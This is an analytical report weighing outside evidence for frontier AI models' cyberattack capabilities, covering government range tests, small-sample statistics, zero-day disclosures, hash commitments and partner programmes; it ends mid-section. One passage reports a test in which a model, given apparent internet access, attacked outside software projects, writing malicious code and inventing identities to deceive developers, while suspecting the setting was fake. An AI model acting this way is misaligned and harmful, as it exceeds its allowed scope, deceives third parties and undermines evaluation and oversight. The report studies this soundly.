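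In April 2026, AISI published the first detailed outside test of Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

AISI also ran Mythos Preview ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the attack, succeeding in three attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. However, it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT parts, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

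AISI concluded that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, provided that someone has already given it a way in. Because its ranges have no active defenders, AISI wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems. AISI didn't test the model against good defences, so nobody can cite this evaluation to show that the model fails against them or that it meets a threshold that mentions hardened targets.

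AISI tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. The model completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, according to The Decoder and Digital Watch, but AISI reported three of ten in a later post. The two figures may be for different versions of the model, since The Decoder mentions GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for security work, when describing a chart from that post.

By then AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in three of ten. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. Anthropic gave this newer version to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The better-known April result, three in ten on The Last Ones, therefore understates the capability of the model those partners used.

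### What ten attempts can show

If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could easily be much higher or lower than 30%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit a result reasonably well. For an observed success rate *p* in *n* attempts, the 95% interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

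For three successes in ten, this gives 0.36 ± 0.25, or about 11% to 60%. A simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), is unreliable in small samples. If a model fails every time, the formula gives a range of zero to zero, which wrongly implies that a few failures are enough to rule out success.

| Model | Range | Completed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (as first reported) | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
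| Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

There are too few runs to rank GPT-5.5 against the earlier Mythos Preview. If both models had a true success rate of 25%, their scores over ten attempts would differ by at least one success about four times in five. To distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 20% by the usual standards of reliability, AISI would need roughly 290 attempts per model.

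Even the improvement from three completions to six could be due to chance. Two models with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The better evidence that the newer version is stronger is that it finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never done.

The average number of completed steps uses more of the data, because a run that stops at step 30 counts for more than one that stops at step 5. In the chart that The Decoder reproduced, GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos Preview both averaged around 22 steps, which is another reason to treat them as roughly equal on this range.

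A single genuine completion shows that a model can carry out the whole attack, so none of this weakens the main finding. The intervals matter more for claims that one model is better than another, or that an attacker could rely on a model.

### Why one score appears as both 73% and 68.6%

AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks. The two outlets that covered AISI's GPT-5.5 results both give Mythos Preview's score as 68.6%, without explaining the change.

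AISI probably changed the set of tasks, or reran or regraded some of them, between the two reports. The newer version of Mythos Preview is unlikely to explain the lower score, since it was stronger than the earlier version and should have scored higher. The same coverage also still lists the earlier version's three completions of The Last Ones as Mythos Preview's result.

Whatever the cause, the gap between Mythos Preview's two scores, 73% and 68.6%, is small. AISI said in April that it ran each of these tasks five times. The expert scores in the later comparison are 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All four match whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would be 21 tasks with five attempts each. If that inference is right, Mythos Preview succeeded 72 times and GPT-5.5 75 times. A score of 73% on the same tasks would mean 77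 successes, only five more than Mythos Preview's 72.

The Wilson interval for 72 successes in 105 attempts is about 59% to 77%, which includes all of these scores for the two models. The real uncertainty is larger because five attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than attempts at five different tasks.

A comparison between models should use figures from the same report. Mythos Preview appears to lead when its 73% from April is set beside GPT-5.5's 71.4%, but the later comparison puts GPT-5.5 ahead. Neither lead is strong evidence that one model is more capable than the other.

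The difference between versions does explain some other disagreements about Mythos Preview. Epoch AI points out that people who saw little difference between it and GPT-5.5 were sometimes relying on tests of the earlier version. On its combined index, the version that partners received was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. Some of the older tests could hardly show this because both models scored near the maximum.

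### What the American institute adds

AISI's closest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In July 2026, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). By then, four closed models had completed the range, and the best two had done so in six and seven out of ten attempts.

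The institutes tested the American models with safeguards off, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and said the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited them to a selective set of tests.

Kimi K3's results also show how much the choice of measure matters. One completion in ten attempts has a Wilson interval of 2% to 40%, which overlaps with the interval for six in ten. The average number of steps and ExploitBench, the test on known flaws in V8, both separate the models much more clearly. In ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not run its own code using any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so with 20 on average.

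CAISI had tested another Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, earlier that month. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's cyber capabilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. CAISI based this judgement on a set of tests, and the two models did not perform equally on every one. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16.

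Such comparisons can help a reader judge a threshold claim indirectly. If a developer says its model is below a threshold, but an institute finds it about as capable as a model that another developer placed above a similar threshold, the difference needs explaining. The comparisons don't show whether a model has crossed a written threshold, and neither institute claims they do.

### Irregular on Astra

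In OpenAI's September system card, the outside evidence on Astra's cyber capability comes from Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three sets of tests, of which FrontierCyber is the most relevant to the Critical threshold. FrontierCyber gives the model a real, current product, such as a phone or a database, and a goal, such as reading a protected file. Irregular doesn't plant a flaw in the product or suggest a method.

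Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Wilson intervals, 32% to 45% for Astra and 11% to 20% for Sol, don't overlap, so this time the sample is large enough to rank the two models.

Astra's successes included several zero-days. In the latest release of a widely used open-source database, it found a memory flaw and wrote an exploit that let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app with permission to read text messages to also alter or delete them. It also ran its own code through a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape.

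The figure of 86 counts challenges, not zero-days or distinct products. Some challenges use older software with known flaws. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the company also combines the same kinds of target with different goals and starting positions. Exploiting one flaw might therefore solve several challenges. Someone judging whether Astra can break into "many" systems, as OpenAI's threshold requires, would need the number of distinct products.

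Irregular sorts the challenges into four bands by how hard it expects them to be. The results suggest that its predictions are rough.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. Irregular says it can't know a challenge's difficulty in advance because it doesn't know what flaws the products contain. It adjusts its difficulty estimates after seeing how models perform, and advises reading results across the whole set. It also warns against comparing scores from different dates, because a challenge becomes easier once someone publishes the flaw.

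Neither model solved an Elite challenge, but there were only seven. If the seven were a random sample of similar challenges, the Wilson interval for zero successes would run up to about 35%. A model with a 35% chance of solving each one would still fail all seven about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). For Kimi K3, which had no successes on 41 flaws, the upper limit would be about 9%. Irregular didn't choose the Elite challenges at random, so 35% is only a rough guide to the uncertainty that seven failures leave.

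In Irregular's other two sets of tests, Astra was much better than Sol at breaking into systems but not noticeably better at staying hidden, so its gains may not carry over to defended networks. On CyScenarioBench, which consists of long, multi-stage attacks, Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for Sol, and it completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. On short tasks about evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%.

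CyScenarioBench also gives a rough comparison with Anthropic's models. Epoch AI lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for its successor, Claude Mythos 5, and says Irregular confirmed that scores from different laboratories were comparable. That was in June, before Irregular tested Astra, so the comparison holds only if the test hasn't changed since. Outsiders can't run the test to check, because Irregular keeps the tasks private to stop models from learning them in training, as Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* explains.

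### Can Irregular and OpenAI both be right?

Irregular concluded that attackers using Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI says Astra meets its Critical threshold, and both conditions for that level mention hardened targets. To its credit, OpenAI repeated Irregular's sentence in its own system card, but it did not explain how this finding fits with Astra meeting the Critical threshold.

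OpenAI's and Irregular's results may seem to conflict because the two organisations had Astra attack different things. OpenAI's staff had it attack a browser and an operating-system kernel. Irregular's challenges include phones, and some require a model to start from an incoming text message and gain control that survives a restart. That may well be harder than Astra's attack on the operating system OpenAI chose, where it started with an ordinary user's access. Irregular doesn't say which challenges are Elite, so outsiders can't match them against OpenAI's targets. The browser results would be the best place to look for a real contradiction. OpenAI reported a complete attack that escaped the sandbox, while the one browser success Irregular describes had the content sandbox off. Irregular hasn't reported that Astra failed against that browser with the sandbox on.

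If different targets are the whole explanation, OpenAI's results stand, but its claim about "many" systems looks weaker. Irregular's tests show Astra breaking into a fairly wide range of products, and OpenAI's show it breaking into two hardened ones. The threshold requires a model to break into a range of hardened systems, which neither set of tests shows.

The set-ups also differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access, the target's source code, up to 64 copies of itself and up to 41 hours. Irregular ran its tests without internet access, and its post doesn't give the number of hours, tokens or copies. Astra may have failed the Elite challenges because it ran out of time or couldn't look things up. If so, OpenAI's result is the better guide to the threshold, which concerns the model's full ability. This explanation is the easiest to test, because Irregular could rerun the seven Elite challenges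 with OpenAI's set-up and publish the result, even if it kept the targets secret.

The third possibility is that the two organisations use "hardened" differently. If the word means current patches and production defences, the official release of OpenAI's browser qualifies. Irregular's "fully hardened" suggests something stricter, but Irregular doesn't define the term. AISI's phrase is "well-defended", and the future ranges it describes would include live monitoring and people responding to the attack. By that standard, neither OpenAI's browser test nor its kernel test would count, and Astra's flat score on evasion would matter a great deal. OpenAI's framework doesn't define "hardened" either, so whether there is a conflict depends on which definition the reader chooses.

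The differences in targets and set-up can probably explain the results, with the wording making the conflict look sharper than it is. Irregular's failures should therefore lower a reader's confidence in OpenAI's finding a little, but they don't refute it. Suppose Irregular would see no success against fully hardened targets 60% of the time if Astra met the threshold, and 90% of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is then two-thirds, and a reader who was 80% confident in the finding should drop to about 73%.

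Irregular provides good outside support for the claim that Astra finds and exploits zero-days in real products far more often than Sol did. But OpenAI's September finding relies on OpenAI's own tests for the claim that Astra can do this to hardened products.

### What a model can do and what it chooses to do

On 7 August, OpenAI said that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. The September system card includes AISI's work, but in the sections on how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it. Readers could easily mistake a headline about that work for outside confirmation of the Critical finding.

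In one of these tests, AISI put Astra in a simulation of a difficult hacking exercise where internet access seemed to be on by accident. OpenAI reports that when the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. Its attacks included writing malicious code for the projects and inventing identities to deceive their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside projects in 2 of 500 runs.

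The rate fell from 12% to 0.4% although the model's ability stayed the same, so the test measured how Astra behaves under different instructions rather than what it is able to do. Other language models simulated the response to every action Astra took, so the test also couldn't have shown whether the attacks would have worked, for example whether a real developer would have accepted malicious code.

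The low rate also does not show that Astra lacks the ability, since a model can be capable of an attack and decline to carry it out. Even as evidence about behaviour, the result is uncertain, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and AISI did not yet know how much that affected what it did. The finding matters for judging safeguards, which have to stop unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people, but it is almost irrelevant to whether Astra meets a capability threshold.

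AISI has since tested GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on a company network with no planted way in. This removes one of the main weaknesses of The Last Ones, which has a deliberate path for the attacker to find. Success on such a network is stronger evidence about real attacks than completing The Last Ones, but failure is harder to interpret because the testers can't be sure a way in existed.

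## Flaws found in real software and proof that comes later

OpenAI supported its finding about Astra partly with zero-days in products it has not named. Anthropic relied more heavily on zero-days in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and had no public benchmark hard enough to measure the model.

Finding a previously unknown flaw in real software is strong evidence of a model's ability, because the model cannot have memorised the flaw and the software's maintainers can check the report. Their confirmation is credible because they don't work for the AI developer and most are reluctant to admit that their own product was unsafe.

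A company can report a flaw that others have already found. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity found several cases in which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. In another case, the rival firm AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it. The model may still have found these flaws unaided, since a fix only a few weeks old would seldom have been in its training data.

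Evidence from flaws found in real software is delayed because, under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details later. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the usual wait is 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The wait protects users, but it means a claim about a new model makes the news months before outsiders can examine the best evidence for it.

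### The April 2026 post

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a simple method. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, asked the model to find a security flaw, and let it read the code and run experiments. They had each copy of the model focus on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain flaws. They then used a final copy to check whether each reported flaw was real and important.

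The post's best-known result comes from a different test, which used flaws that were already known. Claude Opus 4.6 had found them in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and Mozilla had patched them in the next version. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times.

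The 181 are successful attempts, not separate flaws. The target was a test program that imitated part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox, according to a footnote in the post. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, not Mythos Preview as Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) stated. That article also described the result as "181 usable attacks", but an attacker would have needed a second exploit to get out of the real browser's sandbox. The comparison between the two models is still informative, because both worked on the same flaws.

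Anthropic also ran its models once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about a thousand open-source projects, and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Level five means full control over what the program does next. Mythos Preview reached it on ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each got as far as level three once. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* wrongly reported that the older models had each reached level five once, which implied that they could already take full control of a program occasionally.

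The results of the search for zero-days were more mixed than the headlines suggested.

| Target | What Mythos Preview did | What limits the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for security | Found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash the machine | A crash does not give control |
| FFmpeg, which processes video | Found a 16-year-old flaw | Anthropic thought it would be hard to exploit |
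| An unnamed virtual machine monitor, which keeps cloud customers' systems apart | Found a flaw that lets one customer's system corrupt the host's memory | The model could not write a working exploit |
| FreeBSD, an operating system | Found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw that gives an attacker anywhere on the internet full control of a file server | Several standard defences did not apply to that part of the code |
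| Linux kernel | Combined up to four flaws to go from ordinary user to full control | It could not exploit any flaw remotely, even after several thousand scans |
| Major web browsers | Exploited flaws in all of them | Anthropic's staff helped to make some of the exploits more severe |

Carlini and colleagues write that every exploit they discuss worked against a "fully hardened system", but by their own account the Firefox test had no sandbox, and the two Linux exploits they explain at length need a permission that most hardened machines disable. Those two exploits also used flaws that already had patches.

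Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold to compare these results with, but OpenAI's zero-day condition for Critical requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems. Working exploits in every major operating system and browser would fit "many" better than anything OpenAI published about Astra in September. In April, this was also the hardest claim for readers to check, because the browser flaws had no patches and Anthropic withheld the details.

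Anthropic wrote that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. Another passage applies the figure to "potential vulnerabilities", many of which no human had reviewed. The percentage mainly reflects how recently the search began and does not show how many of the flaws were real.

### Whether there were "thousands" of serious flaws

In the post, Anthropic said it had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, the top two ratings, but acknowledged that it could not be certain the ratings were right. As evidence, it cited 198 of the model's reports that security contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic wrote that if those results held for the rest, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more high ones.

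Anthropic doesn't describe drawing the 198 reports at random. It says it sent the most severe bugs to human reviewers first, and the model's ratings may be less accurate for the others. If the reports were a random sample, 198 would be enough, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 84% to 93% for the 89% figure.

Agreeing on a flaw's severity is also different from agreeing that the flaw is real. Anthropic did not say how many of the 198 reports turned out to be false, or how it would have counted those in the 89%. A high severity rating doesn't show that anyone can exploit the flaw, either. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw as unexploitable after reading the code, and they learned that it was exploitable only from the working exploit.

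Six weeks later, Anthropic published a larger review. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical, and reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of them. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as both real and high or critical. Of the rest, 165 were not valid and 493 were real but less serious than the model had rated them. Applying the 62.4% to all 6,202 gives Anthropic's new estimate of nearly 3,900. That is still consistent with the earlier claim of "thousands", although reviewers did not confirm more than a third of the serious ratings they checked.

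The latest agreement figure is close to the original 89%, but it seems to exclude most of the model's overestimates. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) compares the model's ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 flaws and finds 88% exact agreement. The table covers only flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists those it has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to serious ones. By May, reviewers had rejected or downgraded 658 reports that the model rated high or critical, but the November table contains only 57 such downgrades.

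Even in this favourable selection, the firms upheld only 170 of the model's 302 "critical" ratings. They rated 189 flaws critical in all, including some the model had rated lower, and rated another 1,222 high. Some serious flaws may not be in the table yet, but the projection of more than a thousand critical flaws is still far from confirmed.

The evidence for the broader claim is much stronger. By 2 November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 as real. These include findings from other Claude models and from several more months of searching. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total also includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic pays for these reviews and acknowledges that a firm may have misjudged some findings.

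### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic wanted to be held to claims whose details it could not yet publish, so it used a standard technique called a hash commitment.

1. The company writes a report about a flaw, or the exploit itself, and saves it as a file.
2. It runs the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters. This string serves as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the fingerprint completely.
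3. The company publishes the fingerprint and keeps the file secret. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the fingerprint.
4. When it is safe to do so, the company publishes the file.
5. Anyone can run the published file through the same function. If the fingerprints match, it is the original file, because finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

A match proves that the text existed when the fingerprint appeared and hasn't been altered since, but not that the text is correct, that the flaw matters, or that a model rather than a person found it. Carlini and colleagues admit that the files "could be empty". Until the company opens a commitment, it is therefore very weak evidence about a model. It is slightly better than a bare assertion, because a company that never opens its commitments will eventually look like it was bluffing.

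A company could also commit to many reports and open only the ones that turned out well. Anthropic's ledger, which had 7,349 entries in November, offers some protection against this. The company says it never removes a fingerprint, and it marks withdrawn entries, so readers can at least count them.

A fingerprint proves only that a text existed by the day outsiders could first see the fingerprint. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company warns that this date may be earlier than the day it calculated the fingerprint. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*, an opened entry about the encryption library Botan, gives a commitment date of 28 March, but its sealed text contains a creation date of 14 May. By then the flaw had been public for five weeks, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), its record in an open database of flaws. This fingerprint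 therefore can't show that Anthropic knew of the flaw before the public did. The patch and the public record are much better evidence that the flaw was real.

### What Anthropic has opened since

The April post contained 15 fingerprints. Anthropic promised to replace each with the document behind it once disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after reporting the flaw. As of 17 July, it had replaced none of them. The last deadline would be 20 August if Anthropic had reported every flaw by the day of the post, but it may have reported some later, and the post doesn't give the dates. Readers can check whether Anthropic kept the promise by looking for documents in place of those 15 fingerprints, since opened entries in the later ledger don't show whether it did.

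Botan shows why. In April, Anthropic said that one of its 15 commitments concerned a critical flaw in certificate checking that had become public that morning. The Botan flaw fits this description, and its public record appeared the same day. Anthropic opened its ledger entry on 2 June, but the entry has a new fingerprint in a different format, so it can't be compared with the April one. Six weeks later, Anthropic still hadn't opened the April fingerprint, although there was little left to keep secret.

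The unnamed virtual machine monitor was probably Amazon's Firecracker. Amazon's cloud division confirmed a flaw in Firecracker, released a fix and thanked Anthropic for the report (AWS, 2026). It said that only users who had turned on an optional feature, which is off by default, were at risk. This supports Anthropic's claim that the flaw was real, but the April description, which didn't mention this limit, made the flaw sound more alarming.

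In June, Garrity criticised Anthropic's handling of the ledger. It had shown the same 27 fixed flaws since its launch nearly three weeks earlier, and ten undisclosed findings were past the 90-day mark. It also left out the FreeBSD flaw, the only one with a public identifier in the original announcement. He found that the company's disclosure policy gave inconsistent deadlines, and that the ledger gave severity ratings without the measurements behind them. Anthropic has since addressed some of this, and by November the dashboard listed the FreeBSD flaw and more than 90 other public records, covering software such as OpenSSL, the database PostgreSQL and the web server nginx.

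### How many flaws have patches

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, preserved the dashboard's totals from May, which can be compared with those from November.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside firm's review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
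| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch rose from 6% to 12%. The two columns are not perfectly comparable because the November reports exclude many duplicates that Anthropic discovered in the autumn. Nearly two-thirds of the reported flaws had gone to maintainers without an outside firm's review, which some maintainers had requested. Anthropic warns that these unreviewed reports may contain false positives.

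In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic had already given three reasons in May: most reports were still within the 90-day window, some patches go uncounted because maintainers release them without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

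The first explanation no longer works for the early reports. By November, more than five months had passed since all the flaws in the May total were reported. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws in that group, only about 40% of the group would have a known patch. Duplicates in the May total would raise that figure somewhat, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

There is good independent evidence that security reports are overloading maintainers. In daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, says he receives more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Most now come from people using AI, and the reports are better than ever, so each takes serious work and he spends almost all his days on them.

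A missing patch is therefore weak evidence that a reported flaw isn't real. A patch is better evidence that a flaw is real, but it doesn't show that anyone could exploit it, since maintainers also fix minor bugs. The dashboard tracks only open-source software, so these counts don't cover the closed-source browsers and operating systems in Anthropic's April claims.

### What maintainers have said

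The strongest confirmation comes from Mozilla, which says in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that it fixed an "unprecedented number" of security bugs with help from Mythos Preview and other models. It had previously considered most AI-written bug reports "unwanted slop". According to a summary on daily.dev, Mozilla attributed 271 of the bugs to Mythos Preview and rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Its system ran a reproducible test for each suspected bug to rule out false alarms.

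Mozilla rated and fixed these flaws itself, which makes them far better evidence than a developer's count of candidates. Anthropic points out that 271 is more than ten times the number Mozilla found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. That comparison is a less reliable measure of the models, because Mozilla was building its search system over the same period, and a better system would have found more bugs with either model.

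There is less evidence for OpenBSD and FFmpeg. Anthropic said on its launch page that maintainers had patched the flaws it named as examples, and the April post reports that FFmpeg's developers fixed three more in version 8.1. Neither project appears among the public vulnerability records on the November dashboard, although maintainers can fix a flaw without requesting a record. The dashboard does list two Linux kernel flaws that could give an ordinary user full control. These patches and records support the claim that the flaws exist, but they don't show how serious or difficult maintainers thought the flaws were.

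FreeBSD confirmed its flaw in an advisory on 26 March, but critics have disputed what the finding proves. The advisory credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude" without naming a model. The critic flyingpenguin pointed this out in *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, arguing that an earlier Claude model had found the flaw. Carlini replied that Mythos Preview had found it during internal use. The critic accepted this for the sake of argument, but noted that another company had exploited the flaw with Opus 4.6 within days and that all eight open-weight models AISLE tested had detected it.

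These objections weaken the claim that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaw, but they do less to weaken the claim that it found and exploited the flaw on its own. According to Carlini and colleagues, people had to guide Opus 4.6 to its exploit. Detecting a flaw is also much easier if the tester already knows where it is and shows the model the right code, so the AISLE result depends heavily on what the models were given. AISLE sells an AI tool for finding flaws, which gives it a commercial interest in the answer.

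curl's experience was the least flattering to Anthropic. Stenberg never got direct access to Mythos Preview, but someone who had it scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the results in May. The report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives describing behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and the team classed the fifth as an ordinary bug. The word "confirmed" had come from the model.

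Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", but allowed that it might do better on other code. He also said the report explained its roughly twenty ordinary bugs well and contained few errors. New flaws were unusually hard to find in curl because other AI tools had already led to between two and three hundred fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

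Stenberg's results are good evidence that the model's own count of serious flaws shouldn't be taken as a count of real ones. They are weaker evidence about its ability to write exploits, because the scan only looked for flaws. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. Stenberg could therefore be right that Mythos Preview was little better than other tools at finding flaws in curl, even if it was far better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting flaws in Firefox.

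## Statements by partners with early access

Partners with early access run a model themselves, often months before the public can, whereas Stenberg had to judge Mythos Preview from a report that somebody else sent him. What the partners publish ranges from careful testing to something close to advertising.

### Who the partners are

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Mythos Preview, began on 7 April 2026 with eleven outside partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and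 $125 per million output tokens. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, which first had to meet its security requirements.

Some partners also do business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Mythos Preview to participants through their cloud platforms, and $2.5 million of Anthropic's donations to open-source security went through the Linux Foundation. But *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, the security company Tenable's account of its own testing, says participants can't build the model into anything they sell.

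A partner that praises OpenAI's models may be advertising its own product, because OpenAI's Daybreak programme lets partners sell what they build. Its Blue tier gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with looser safeguards, and its Red tier gives them models trained for security work. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) named 16 "cyber partners", including Accenture, IBM, Cisco, Cloudflare and the security firm SpecterOps. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, partners can embed the models in their products or use them in services their staff run. There were more than 35 such products and services by 3 September, when OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, mainly for organisations with small security budgets.

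Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks belong to both programmes. So does Cloudflare, which CyberScoop listed among the companies already using OpenAI's cyber models in May. These companies could run both developers' models on the same code and publish the results, but they would risk annoying a supplier.

Most of the partners who know Astra best are anonymous. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the first "alpha testers" with full access to the model's hacking abilities included the US government, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations involved.

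### What partners may publish

Glasswing partners could not speak freely at first because their agreements contained confidentiality terms, Babu (2026) reported in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, the press or the public, subject to the usual norms for disclosing flaws. A partner's silence before mid-May is therefore not evidence that it found the model disappointing.

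Anthropic told Reuters that the partners had asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared becoming targets. But according to *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), from the office of Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer, Anthropic had required a non-disclosure agreement and changed course after he complained. Gottheimer urged OpenAI to let its partners share findings too. OpenAI did not address this in its August and September announcements about Daybreak.

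### Endorsements

Cisco wrote, on joining Glasswing, "The world of cybersecurity has fundamentally changed." The statement doesn't describe anything Mythos Preview did, so it isn't direct evidence about any threshold. It isn't very independent, since Anthropic chose Cisco and Cisco was announcing its own part in the project. Nobody can check it, because it contains no result. Cisco would probably have written something similar about any impressive model, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

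The endorsements that OpenAI published in August are mostly about plans. An Accenture executive said that the partnership "will strengthen business resilience", and a Cisco executive said that his company was "exploring" how to integrate the models. The partners were discussing OpenAI's existing cyber models. The newest of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was below Critical, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). A reader could easily connect the partners' remarks with OpenAI's announcement, three days earlier, that it could not rule out Critical for Astra.

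When OpenAI launched Astra, it quoted customers on programming, legal work and computer use, but not on cybersecurity. It also cited no partners when it announced that Astra meets the Critical threshold. Partner statements therefore do little to support or undermine that finding.

### Reports of a partner's own use

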